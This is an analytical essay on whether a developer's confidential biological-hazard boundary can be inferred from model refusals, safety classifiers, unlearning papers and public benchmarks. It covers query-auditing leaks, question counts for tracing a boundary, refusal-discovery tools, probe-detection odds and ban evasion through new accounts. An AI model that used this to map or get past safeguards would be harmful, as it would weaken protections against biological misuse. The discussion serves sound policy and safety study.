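# Inferring a secret biological hazard boundary from model refusals and unlearning results

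## What is kept secret about a biological hazard boundary, and what outsiders can see

A biological hazard boundary is the line an AI developer draws between biological knowledge its system may give and knowledge it withholds. Most of these systems are large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. Developers draw the line because much of the biology these systems can explain is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or start an outbreak. They tend to publish the outline of their policy and keep its exact terms confidential.

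The confidentiality is incomplete because the public uses these systems every day. Anyone with an account can ask a question and see whether they get an answer. Researchers also publish papers on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and some release the altered models for download. It is an open question how much of the confidential part someone could infer from this evidence, and who would benefit.

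### How a system withholds knowledge

The oldest method is to train the model to refuse certain requests, but developers no longer rely on refusal alone. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer dual-use ones only in general terms, without steps that a novice could follow. These general answers are harder to interpret as evidence of the boundary than refusals are, because a user may not notice that something is missing.

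Many developers add a safety classifier, a smaller automated model that checks requests or answers and triggers a block. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's staff write rules, which they call a constitution, produce training examples from them, and train the classifier on the examples. In its system card for GPT-5 (a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which sorts each answer into a category to determine whether the user may see it.

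When the system blocks a request, it may refuse to answer or use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model to answer instead. Some blocks are false positives, meaning that they stop harmless requests by mistake. Others are deliberate and cover the safety margin, which is content that is probably harmless but close to the boundary.

Refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge inside the model, while unlearning and data filtering aim to produce a model without it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The forget set is the set of documents or questions that define what to remove. Data filtering removes chosen documents before training so that the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents in two steps. A keyword list first flagged suspect documents using little compute,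 and a classifier then checked the flagged documents so that harmless ones could be kept.

Researchers need a test to find out whether either technique has worked, but publishing a set of hazardous questions would itself be dangerous. They therefore use a proxy benchmark, a public test of knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but that its makers judge safe to release. The standard one in this field is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy).

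The precaution rests on the idea of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Such a risk is one reason to keep a hazard boundary confidential, because a precise account of what is dangerous, and why, could instruct someone who wants to cause harm. Another reason is to prevent evasion, since a person who knows exactly how a safeguard works may find it easier to get past. OpenAI gave this second reason in 2025, when it said it was "holding back sensitive details that could help bad actors get around our safeguards." A rule may teach nothing dangerous and still help someone evade a safeguard, so an argument for hiding it on one ground does not carry over to the other.

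### The written criteria, the deployed boundary and the actual hazard

"The boundary" can mean any of three things, though people speak of it as a single line. The written criteria are the rules for what belongs on each side. The deployed boundary is the line the running system enforces, including its errors and safety margin. The actual hazard is what would help someone cause biological harm, regardless of the rules.

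An example shows how far they can differ. Suppose a guild of stage magicians offers the public an assistant that answers questions about magic. To avoid spoiling shows, the guild adopts a rule that the assistant must not explain how any trick works if a member has performed it in the past ten years. The guild trains a classifier on examples of the rule and uses it to check each question.

| Question | Written criteria | What the system does | Actual hazard |
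|---|---|---|---|
| How does the Glass Staircase, last season's hit, work? | Withhold | Blocks | The answer would spoil the show |
| How do theaters clean large mirrors? | Allow | Blocks | None |
| How does the Paper Moon, a new trick by an obscure member, work? | Withhold | Answers | The answer would spoil the show |
| How does the Floating Piano, last performed twelve years ago, work? | Allow | Answers | A member is about to revive the trick |
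| How does the Endless Scarf, performed last month, work? | Withhold | Blocks | None: toy shops sell it with instructions |

The mirror question is a false positive. The guild may have wanted this error, if the Glass Staircase depends on a mirror and the guild would rather block a few harmless questions than let a damaging one through. In the Paper Moon case, the classifier missed something the rule forbids, perhaps because no training example resembled it. In the Floating Piano and Endless Scarf cases, the system follows the rule exactly, but the rule itself is factually wrong.

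An outsider sees only that the system blocked three requests and answered two. They cannot tell from this that one block came from an oversensitive classifier, another from a rule that addressed no danger, and only the third from a real risk.

Real systems have the same gaps. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including borderline questions and examples that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught about 84 percent of the material it should have flagged, and about 65 percent of its flags were correct. OpenAI says it accepted extra false alarms to miss less. Error rates are probably much lower on everyday questions, but an outsider trying to find the boundary has to ask borderline ones, where the system's behavior is a poor guide to the rules.

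The written criteria can also miss the actual hazard. OpenAI says that its policy boundaries may conflict with expert judgment, because experts do not fully agree about dual-use technology, and that it errs on the side of caution. So even a complete copy of the rules would show only what the company believes to be dangerous.

There may also be more than one deployed boundary, with ordinary users seeing the one set for the public. When GPT-5 was released, OpenAI was building a program to give vetted life scientists detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking weapons-related answers. Anthropic has a program that verifies life scientists and gives them more permissive safeguards.

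### Coverage, edge and reasons

Someone could also learn three different things about a line: its coverage (which subjects it touches), its edge (exactly where it runs), and its reasons (why each item is thought dangerous). For the magicians' guild, the coverage is the workings of current tricks, and the edge is the ten-year limit. The reason for withholding an answer about the Glass Staircase might be that one hidden object gives the whole illusion away. A person who learns that reason has learned most of the trick, so reasons come closest to being an information hazard in their own right.

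Developers seldom keep secret which topics a boundary covers. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* names the fields of biology in which users of its Fable models should expect blocks, and advises professional biologists not to rely on those models for now. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card goes further and sets out a taxonomy with three main categories: help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, practical assistance that could serve good or bad ends, and general scientific explanation that would not equip anyone to do laboratory work.

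That taxonomy already shows roughly where the boundary lies. A reader could use it to place a textbook question on one side and a flagrant request on the other. The questions in between are harder to place because they depend on how the company interprets "meaningfully" in the phrase "meaningfully uplifting assistance." OpenAI's biological content policy would settle such cases, but it is not public. OpenAI did show the policy and the design of its monitors to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The system card summarizes an internal report, and the company considers the report's further details unsuitable for publication.

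Some reasons are public too, in general terms. OpenAI says that it worries mainly about novices who might become able to make known biological threats, and also about experts who might work more easily. It does not publish an item-by-item account of which knowledge would matter to these people and how much. Similarly, Anthropic reports that it rewrote its classifier's rules to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, with advice from internal and external experts, but its announcement does not include the rules.

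A developer could in principle publish the rules that define a boundary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety classifier that anyone can download, prints an example constitution that lists harmless subjects such as fraud prevention and journalism about war. These entries are broad and reveal little more than a company's help page would. In biology, the secrets that matter are usually the exact location of the boundary and the detailed reasons for it.

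### What an outsider can observe

The most direct evidence is the system's own answers and blocks. A few questions will confirm that a topic is covered, and many closely spaced ones could in principle trace the edge, subject to the errors described above. Blocks reveal little about the reasons for them, since a block looks the same whatever the reason.

The developer decides how much a user sees of a block. Anthropic's Fable models display a notice when a fallback has happened and a label showing which model answered. The user may still not know the cause. According to Anthropic, the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Developers can also change what users see in response to pressure. The software developer Simon Willison reported an outcry over an Anthropic policy on requests about AI development, not biology. Under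 that policy, the system would give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic apologized and made those interventions visible.

Differences between versions of a system are a second source of information. If last month's version blocked a question and this month's answers it, the deployed boundary has moved, and a collection of such questions shows roughly what content it moved across. Developers sometimes publish the date of a change. The same help page lists a change to the biology classifier on August 6, 2026. But it is hard for outsiders to tell what changed. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be because the newer model applies the same rules better.

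Research papers describe methods in detail and often give the target of the filtering or unlearning, so they can reveal what a boundary covers, part of where its edge lies and occasionally the reasons for it. But that boundary may not be one a company uses. O'Brien and colleagues write that drawing a precise line for a real product is hard and usually leaves gray areas that people can exploit. They set that problem aside and aimed their filter at WMDP, the public benchmark. A close reader can learn where their research filter draws the line, but the paper does not address whether any commercial developer's line is nearby.

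Outsiders can inspect released models more thoroughly. The same team published models trained with and without filtering but withheld the documents the filter removed. An outsider can ask both models the same questions to see what knowledge the filtering took away, which shows what the filter covers and partly shows where its edge lies. A downloaded model also runs on the user's own machine, so no company monitors the questions or closes the account.

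The topic headings and questions in public benchmarks show what they cover, but their makers take care not to reveal where the hazard boundary lies. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* explains that, while preparing the benchmark, reviewers removed the questions they judged especially hazardous and kept them private. A reader can conclude that the missing questions are more dangerous than the published ones, but not how much more dangerous or why.

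### Who is looking

Two kinds of observer have an interest in this evidence. The first is the legitimate critic, a scientist, auditor, journalist or regulator who wants to check the boundary while keeping to the law and the terms of use. They may ask whether the system blocks ordinary research, whether it lets dangerous material through, or whether the developer's notion of danger is sound. Knowing the boundary's coverage is not enough to answer these questions. The critic needs to know where the edge lies across enough cases to support a general claim, and needs to know the reasons for a particular placement to argue that it is mistaken.

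The determined actor seeks harmful capability and will spend time and money and break rules to get it. Such actors range from lone amateurs to the offensive weapons programs that several states probably maintain, according to a US intelligence assessment cited by Anthropic. Such an actor needs only one gap in the boundary, not a representative map of all of it. Learning why a topic is restricted is more useful to them than learning where the restriction begins, because the reason points to the knowledge that matters. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit security organization Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports OpenAI's finding that successful misuse would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions.

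A critic and an attacker can look alike to the developer, since both ask many questions close to the line. OpenAI treats persistent probing for dangerous biological content as the main route to misuse, bans accounts for it, and in extreme cases may notify the police. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifier blocks before any answer appears, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A critic who respects the terms of use has to stop when the account is closed, but a determined attacker can open another. OpenAI says it tries to detect people who return.

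Can a developer keep the boundary and the reasons for it secret while the public continues to query the model? Does this secrecy stop people who would misuse the knowledge, or people who would check the developer's judgment?

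## The case that the boundary cannot stay secret while the system answers questions

Suppose an outsider doesn't know whether the magicians' guild withholds tricks that a member has performed in the past five years or in the past ten. They ask the guild's assistant about a trick last performed seven years ago. The assistant will answer under the five-year rule and refuse under the ten-year rule, so the outsider learns which rule the guild uses. The guild cannot prevent this, because the two rules differ only in how the assistant treats questions about tricks last performed between five and ten years ago.

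The same argument applies to any hazard boundary. Two rules that differ in practice lead to different decisions on at least one question, and anyone who asks that question can discard one of the rules. A developer could avoid this only by making the same decision under both rules, but then the choice of rule would not affect users. The evidence also accumulates, because users can compare the decisions they have seen and the developer cannot withdraw them.

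### How a refusal can reveal a secret

Computer scientists encountered this problem in statistical databases, which hold private records about individuals but let outsiders ask for totals, averages and maximums. A program called an auditor checks each question and refuses it if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would expose someone's record. The refusals can expose records too, a problem addressed in *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) and its 2013 journal version, *Denials leak information*.

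Lecture slides by the computer scientist Vitaly Shmatikov include an example that he credits to Nissim (Shmatikov, *Query Auditing*). Adapted to the guild, the example has three magicians who each charge a fee for a show. A theater manager asks the database for the total of the fees and learns that it is $1,500. The manager then asks for the highest fee, and the auditor refuses to answer.

The manager can now work out all three fees. The highest cannot be below $500, or the total would fall short of $1,500. If it were above $500, say $700, the answer would not reveal who charged it, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The highest fee must therefore be exactly $500, and so must the other two.

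A refusal can also make a later answer leak information. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have taken an exam marked from 0 to 100, and the auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal someone's mark almost exactly. Someone asks for the sum of Ana's and Ben's marks, and the auditor refuses. Many pairs of marks give a middling sum, so the refusal implies that both marks are very low or both are very high. The same person then asks for the sum of Ben's and Cleo's marks and learns that it is 50. Ben's mark therefore cannot be close to 100, so his and Ana's are both close to 0, and Cleo's is close to 50. The auditor allowed the second question because it considered only what its answers would reveal and ignored its earlier refusal.

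How much someone learns also depends on what they already know. Shmatikov gives three sums that have many solutions if the unknowns can be any numbers, but only one if each unknown must be 0 or 1. For example, suppose someone learns that exactly one of Ana, Ben and Dov uses a hidden helper, exactly one of Ben and Cleo does, and exactly one of Ana and Cleo does. The last two facts mean that either Ana and Ben both use a helper or neither does. They can't both use one, because only one of Ana, Ben and Dov does. So neither does, and Cleo and Dov both do.

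A hazard boundary that closely follows the danger can leak in the same way, revealing why a question is blocked as well as which questions are blocked. If the guild's assistant blocks the question about cleaning mirrors only while a current show depends on a mirror, anyone who knows that can guess from the block how the Glass Staircase works.

A single block will seldom reveal this much about a real AI system. Someone querying a database knows the auditor's rule and lacks only the data, but someone questioning an AI system usually knows neither the rule nor the facts behind it, and cannot rule out that the block was a mistake.

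### The remedy and its cost

Kenthapadi and colleagues propose that the auditor decide whether to refuse using only what the asker already knows, which is the new question and the earlier questions and answers. They call such an auditor simulatable because the asker could run the same check and predict the result, and so would learn nothing from a refusal.

In the fee example, the manager knows that the total is $1,500 and that the three fees could be equal. A simulatable auditor would refuse to give the highest fee for that reason alone, even in the much more common case where the fees differ and the answer would be harmless.

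Shmatikov considers records that are each 0 or 1. The sum over any group might equal the number of people in it, which would reveal that every record in the group is 1. An auditor that refused whenever this was possible, without checking the actual values, would refuse every sum. Shmatikov concludes that the auditor should perhaps take the actual values into account, but doing so makes refusals leak information.

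Other researchers have looked for solutions with fewer drawbacks. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) reports that an auditor for sums over a large database needs to refuse few questions. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditor that works out what each refusal has leaked and takes this into account when it checks later questions. This would have given the auditor a reason to refuse the second question about the exam.

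With the simulatable remedy, an AI developer would keep the reasons for the boundary secret but reveal exactly where it lies. The guild could announce that its assistant refuses all questions about mirrors, regardless of which shows are running. A refusal would then reveal nothing about the Glass Staircase, but the assistant would also refuse to advise theater cleaners about mirrors.

Anthropic comes fairly close to this approach when it announces which fields of biology its system blocks, but its exemptions for harmless uses depart from it. The exemptions make the system more useful, but they also tie its decisions more closely to what the company believes is dangerous, so each decision reveals more about those beliefs.

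### How many questions it takes to learn a rule

A leak may be too slow to matter. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how to infer rules from examples, offers a way to measure its speed. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) describes a learner who tries to identify a hidden set by questioning someone who knows it. The simplest kind of question is a membership query, in which the learner names one item and finds out whether it is in the set.

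In one of her examples, the hidden set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks. Each answer is yes or no, which is one bit of information. Someone who asks an AI system a question to see whether the system blocks it is making a membership query about the deployed boundary.

Suppose the guild orders 1,024 tricks by when a member last performed them, and withholds the most recent ones, back to some cutoff. An outsider knows that it withholds at least the newest trick, so there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. The outsider asks about the trick in the middle of the list. Either answer eliminates half of the possible cutoffs, and the next question halves the rest. After ten questions only one cutoff remains. Nine would not be enough, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 possibilities.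 A list of a million tricks would take only twenty questions.

Now suppose the guild withholds 20 tricks out of 10,000, and the 20 have nothing in common that an outsider could detect. Angluin proves that such cases have no shortcut by imagining an opponent who answers the learner's questions. With a single hidden item, the opponent does not choose it in advance, but answers no to every question and crosses off the item asked about. Any item still on the list could be the hidden one, so the learner cannot be certain until only one is left, which takes N − 1 questions for N items. Similar reasoning gives 9,999 questions in the worst case for the guild's 20 tricks. An outsider who knew that there were 20 and asked in random order would need about 9,500 on average.

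The outsider learns almost nothing from most of those questions, because they can be 99.8 percent sure beforehand that the guild does not withhold the trick they are asking about. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 tricks from 10,000, so 205 answers could in principle be enough to identify all 20 if each answer eliminated half of the remaining possibilities. Finding just one of the 20 takes about 480 questions on average.

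The outsider needs fewer questions to find the full list if the withheld tricks cluster in a few families and the assistant's refusals follow those families. Suppose the 10,000 tricks fall into 100 families of equal size, such as rope tricks and coin tricks, and all 20 withheld tricks belong to four of them. Suppose also that the assistant refuses any general question about a family that contains a withheld trick. The outsider can identify the four by asking one question about each of the 100 families, then ask about each of the 400 tricks in those four. This takes about 500 questions instead of nearly 10,000.

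Angluin calls a question about a whole group a disjointness query, because it tests whether the group and the hidden set share any members. If the assistant answered general questions about every family and refused only questions about particular tricks, the outsider would lose this shortcut. OpenAI's general answers to dual-use questions may therefore make its boundary harder to trace, whether or not the company intended that.

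Written policies are usually more complicated than a cutoff or a list. They may withhold an answer when certain features occur together, such as when a question concerns a current show, mentions a prop and asks how to build it. Angluin analyzes rules in which any one of several such combinations is enough to withhold an answer. Her learner can propose a complete rule and receive a counterexample, a case the proposal gets wrong. For a rule with 30 possible features and 16 combinations, her method needs at most 17 proposals and 480 membership queries. If the learner finds out that a proposal is wrong but gets no counterexample, some rules of this size require at least 32,767 questions in the worst case.

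Developers are unlikely to correct an outsider's draft of their confidential rules, but users post complaints about blocks that surprised them. If the draft implied that the system would answer a question it blocked, that block is a counterexample to the draft.

Angluin also shows that a learner can test a draft on random cases. A draft that is wrong about more than 1 percent of questions has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 random questions without a mistake. But the test often misses errors about rare items. Someone who believed that the guild withheld nothing would be wrong about only 0.2 percent of the 10,000 tricks, and would pass it more than half the time.

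The guild keeps its rule equally secret in all of these examples, yet the number of questions needed to learn it ranges from ten to tens of thousands. That number depends on the structure of the rule and the kinds of questions that reveal it. Some rules are very hard to learn. Angluin describes an artificial family of N rules, devised by participants in a seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for which a learner needs N − 1 questions even with six kinds of question available.

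A developer has limited freedom to choose a rule like that. The boundary has to follow what the developer believes is dangerous, staff have to be able to write it down, and a classifier has to learn it from examples. The classifier can learn it only if similar questions mostly fall on the same side. An outsider who collects enough examples can use the same regularity to estimate the boundary.

In these counts, a refusal conveys only a no, but some refusals convey more. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, examined 144 refusals in which OpenAI's older GPT-4o model gave no explanation, and found that 72 percent were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons. The stated reason may not be the real one, but if it is, the user learns something that would otherwise have taken many questions to discover, or that no series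 of yes-or-no answers would have revealed.

### Finding the topics that a model refuses

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to map the refusals of real models. They define refusal discovery as the task of listing, without access to a model's training data, every topic the model will not discuss. Their program gets the model to suggest topics, then makes six requests about each one. A topic counts as forbidden if the model declines at least half of them.

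Most developers do not publish the data they use to train refusals, so outsiders usually have no correct list to check their results against. The researchers therefore started with Tulu-3-8B, a small open model whose safety training data are public and cover 36 topics. According to their abstract, the program found 31 of these topics within 1,000 prompts, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30. It found all 16 topics related to harm, including those on misinformation and privacy. The topics it missed, such as a user sharing a dream, had little to do with danger.

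Asking the model to list its forbidden topics worked almost as well and needed fewer prompts. It found 28 of the 36, again including all 16 related to harm, so the topics that Tulu's boundary covered were barely hidden.

Direct questions worked less well on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They missed its refusals on subjects such as human rights and the Chinese political system, but the researchers' program found them. An outsider may therefore need more than direct questions to find refused topics that a model's developer has not announced.

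The program also gave outsiders a more accurate picture of a deployed model's refusal boundary than its developer had. The American company Perplexity had modified DeepSeek's model to remove political censorship and had found none left in its own tests. Rager and colleagues discovered that a compressed version of the modified model still refused ten groups of topics that the uncompressed version would discuss. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed version to customers, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

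Models also withhold information without refusing. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels et al., 2025) compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official UN languages. It found censorship in all three groups, mostly suited to the developer's home audience. Some of this was what the paper calls soft censorship, in which a model leaves information out instead of refusing, so a program that counts refusals would miss it.

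Both studies are good evidence that outsiders can discover which topics a boundary covers. They are much weaker evidence that outsiders can find its exact edge, since a heading such as "weapons and explosives" does not show which questions about weapons a model will answer. They offer almost no evidence about why a model refuses, and Rager and colleagues cannot tell whether a developer intended a particular refusal or the model acquired it by accident during training. Neither study set out to trace a boundary within biology.

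The method might also work less well on the systems that large developers now use for biology. It depends on a feature that most commercial interfaces do not offer. Rager and colleagues add that it finds only refusals that a model can put into words. When a separate safety classifier makes the decision, the main model may have no information about what the classifier blocks.

### From a leak to a complete rule

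None of this shows that outsiders can recover a biological boundary completely or easily. In the guild examples, the outsider already has a list of all the tricks, but in reality someone who has never heard of the Paper Moon cannot ask about it. Angluin makes a similar point when she writes that the learner's choice of language for describing possible rules is crucial to success. In biology, experts are best able to ask about the right items. An expert who wanted to cause harm would probably learn less from the answers than a novice would, but the novice may not know what to ask.

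The calculations also assume that the rule stays the same and every decision follows it. Real systems make mistakes, and a developer could instruct its system to give a false answer instead of refusing. If one decision in ten were wrong, the chance that all ten answers in the cutoff example were right would be only about 35 percent. When the developer revises its rules, some of the answers an outsider has collected go out of date.

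The number of questions matters because developers watch for people who repeatedly probe near the boundary. Ten questions about a cutoff might attract no attention. Someone who asked 500 could lose their account before finishing, and 10,000 would be difficult to pass off as ordinary use.

Even someone who mapped the boundary perfectly might not learn the reasons behind it. The guild may have chosen ten years because members often revive a trick within that time, or because their contracts with theaters last that long. The assistant would block the same questions in either case, so no number of allow-or-block decisions could reveal the real reason. A reason can leak only if it changes what the system does, as it would if the guild blocked questions about mirrors only while a mirror was in use on stage.

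## The case that confidentiality still protects something

Someone can accept that refusals leak information and still want a developer to keep its written criteria confidential, because refusals reveal less than the criteria would. A person who questions a model may find out that a topic is restricted, but they will usually not find out why, or whether the developer worries about that topic more than others. If the developer published its criteria with the reasons attached, anyone could read both.

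### Information hazards in public knowledge

Language models learn largely from text that people can find elsewhere, so much of what a biological boundary restricts is already public. Keeping quiet about it may still prevent harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, a philosophical survey of the harm that true information can do, describes three hazards that help explain why. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something potent, even if it is already in print.

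Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for one that would work, so anyone who draws attention to the most promising few has done part of the search. The more accurately defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more an attacker could gain from reading their conclusions. A developer's criteria for biology, together with the reasons for them, would be a set of such conclusions.

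Some historical evidence supports confidentiality. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterrorism program. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses a laboratory that assembled a virus from commercially made DNA. The experiment was physically harmless, and specialists already knew such things were possible, but news coverage explained the implications to people who would probably not have worked them out. Esvelt leaves the citations out of one paragraph of his article because each reference to a public hazard makes the dangerous details a little easier to find. He also wants the database for screening DNA orders to stay private.

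When an AI developer blocks a topic, the block also draws attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that late attempts at secrecy can publicize the information and show bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous. A system that blocks a topic already gives adversaries this signal, whether or not the developer publishes its rules. The attention-hazard argument can therefore justify hiding only what the blocks do not reveal.

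### Blocks come without reasons or a ranking

Blocks mainly leave out why each item is blocked and which items matter most. Suppose a rival wants to ruin a magic show by exposing a trick. The guild withholds 20 of its 10,000 tricks, and the rival has the skills to expose only two, both among the 20. The rival needs a month to find out whether they can expose any given trick.

If the rival picks tricks at random from all 10,000, they will need about 3,300 months on average to reach one that they can expose. That average falls to seven months if they have learned from the assistant's refusals which 20 tricks the guild withholds, and to one month if the guild's published reasons reveal which two they can expose.

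Keeping the reasons confidential delays the rival by six months here. But the list of 20 tricks helped the rival far more than the reasons would have, and the list is the part that refusals can reveal. Getting it may still take thousands of questions if the tricks have nothing in common.

Lewis and colleagues explain more specifically what makes a reason dangerous. Many threats require several pieces of information, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous because disclosing it removes the most difficulty. Suppose a trick depends on five secrets, four of which are in library books, and the guild's assistant blocks questions about all five. An outsider who sees only the blocks doesn't know which secret to concentrate on. If they could read a written rule saying that the guild cares about the fifth secret because the rest are in print, they would know to work only on that one.

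The protection this offers depends on who is looking. An expert could probably rank the 20 tricks without help. Lewis and colleagues make the same distinction. If the likely adversaries are few and highly capable, they probably already know the easily discovered hazards, so sharing those hazards widely adds little risk. If the adversaries are many and unskilled, publicizing even an insight that an expert would find obvious can be risky, because many of them would never reach it alone. The argument is therefore strongest for novices, who are OpenAI's main concern.

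Rankings of biological risk are also starting to be published, regardless of what developers keep secret. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a test from the biosecurity organization SecureBio that sorts biological questions into three tiers. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions. They placed 249 in the highest tier, which models should refuse for all general users, and 149 in a middle tier that verified researchers should be able to access. Models should always answer the other 144, which include harmless questions about risky subjects. The paper describes the tiers and gives examples of what belongs in each. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the kinds of biological data most likely to enable misuse, so that developers do not have to make these decisions alone.

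People who work on preventing biological attacks evidently think a coarse, three-tier ranking is safe enough to publish, but such a ranking does not identify which item in the top tier matters most or what obstacle it would remove. Marshall and colleagues also describe the threshold of risk as a gradient rather than a solid line, so their tiers do not show where a particular company has drawn its boundary.

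Researchers have had to make the same choice about their own findings. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with limited biology training to perform at or above expert level. The researchers describe this result as a potential attention hazard, but they published it as an early warning, with only aggregated results and no operational detail. Their compromise suggests that a developer could explain its general concerns while withholding its reasons for each item.

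### The boundary moves

A developer can change its rules, so an outsider's reconstruction of them can go out of date. Bostrom describes a similar strategy in military research, where a leading country may accept leaks of its discoveries and stay ahead by making new ones.

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. On August 7, 2026, it announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anyone who had mapped the boundary at launch would then have found much of their map out of date.

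But the change was mostly to the safety margin. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful requests and dual-use research, so the parts of an old map of the boundary that would interest an attacker probably remained accurate. The actual hazard doesn't change when a company rewrites its rules, and a reason that someone has already learned remains true.

Updating a classifier to block fewer harmless requests can even help an attacker. Suppose the guild's assistant blocks 1,050 tricks, of which only 50 would spoil a show. The guild then improves the classifier and removes 85 percent of the harmless blocks, which leaves 150 harmless tricks and the same 50 damaging ones. The chance that a randomly chosen blocked trick is damaging rises from about 5 percent to 25 percent. The wide safety margin annoyed users, but it also made the damaging tricks harder to pick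 out.

A developer could keep refusing harmless questions alongside dangerous ones and randomly change which harmless ones it refuses, but each change would block harmless questions for no reason that users would accept. Most revisions will probably, like Anthropic's, make the boundary follow the danger more closely. An outsider's map of the boundary would then become outdated at the edges, while its core would reveal more about what is dangerous.

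### Probing takes time and expertise

Even when a boundary leaks, the work of mapping it is a barrier, especially for novices who may not know what to ask. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can substitute for other resources and is especially hazardous when it replaces what a malicious person lacks. Written criteria would replace expertise, because a novice could read what a specialist would otherwise have to infer from hundreds of answers.

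This barrier is lower than it looks, because once one person maps the boundary and posts the results, everyone else can learn it with almost no effort. Software can also do part of the mapping, as Rager and colleagues' program did for refused topics.

Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker that records how often leading models refuse the questions they should refuse and answer the ones they should answer. It is meant to encourage better safeguards. Its refusal rates show which models refuse least, but not where any model's boundary lies. Marshall and colleagues worry that someone could compare models and collect from several what no single one would provide. Confidentiality at one company does not address this risk, and they argue for consistent boundaries across companies as the remedy.

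A well-funded weapons program can hire the experts it needs, so the effort of probing would hardly affect it. That effort matters most to an individual or a small group with little training, and only until someone more capable shares their findings.

### Developers can notice probing

Confidentiality is useful even if the secret doesn't last, because it forces people who want to know the boundary to look for it on a system that the developer monitors. Asking a model hundreds of questions near the boundary leaves a trace that the developer can use to identify a dangerous user, while reading a published document leaves the developer nothing to check.

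The effect can be large even if the developer rarely reacts to any one question. Suppose each probe has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leading to a ban. The chance of getting through 1,000 probes without a ban is then 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Half of the people who tried would lose their accounts within 139 probes.

The result depends heavily on the number of probes and the assumed chance of a ban. The table gives the probability of finishing without a ban.

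| Chance of a ban per probe | 10 probes | 500 probes | 1,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.5% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Asking the ten questions that locate a simple cutoff carries little risk at the two lower rates. Asking the roughly 500 questions needed to find 20 tricks clustered in four families is risky at 0.5 percent, but most people would finish at 0.05 percent. Monitoring therefore protects a complicated boundary much better than a simple one.

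The 0.5 percent is an assumption, because no developer has published the real rate. Companies do catch some people. Anthropic has analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. But the number of bans doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many people the company missed. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A good monitoring system would look at the pattern of someone's questions, so the hundredth suspicious question should be more likely to trigger a ban than the first.

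A ban also doesn't have to end the attempt. If each probe has a 0.5 percent chance of triggering a ban, 1,000 probes lead to five bans on average. Someone who opened a new account after each ban would finish the survey after losing about five accounts. If replacing an account took a week, the bans would add about five weeks. The 0.7 percent chance of finishing applies only to someone who gives up after one ban, which a determined actor would not do. Developers can make this harder by recognizing people who return, though they will not recognize everyone.

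This calculation does not apply to models that people run unmonitored on their own hardware. Probing such a model reveals that model's boundary, which may differ from the one a commercial developer enforces. But someone who wants the knowledge itself does not need to map the commercial boundary if a downloaded model will provide the answer.

### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

The best public evidence about real users near the boundary is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

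In the first case, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research (altering an organism to give it new or stronger properties) at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again under new identities within weeks.

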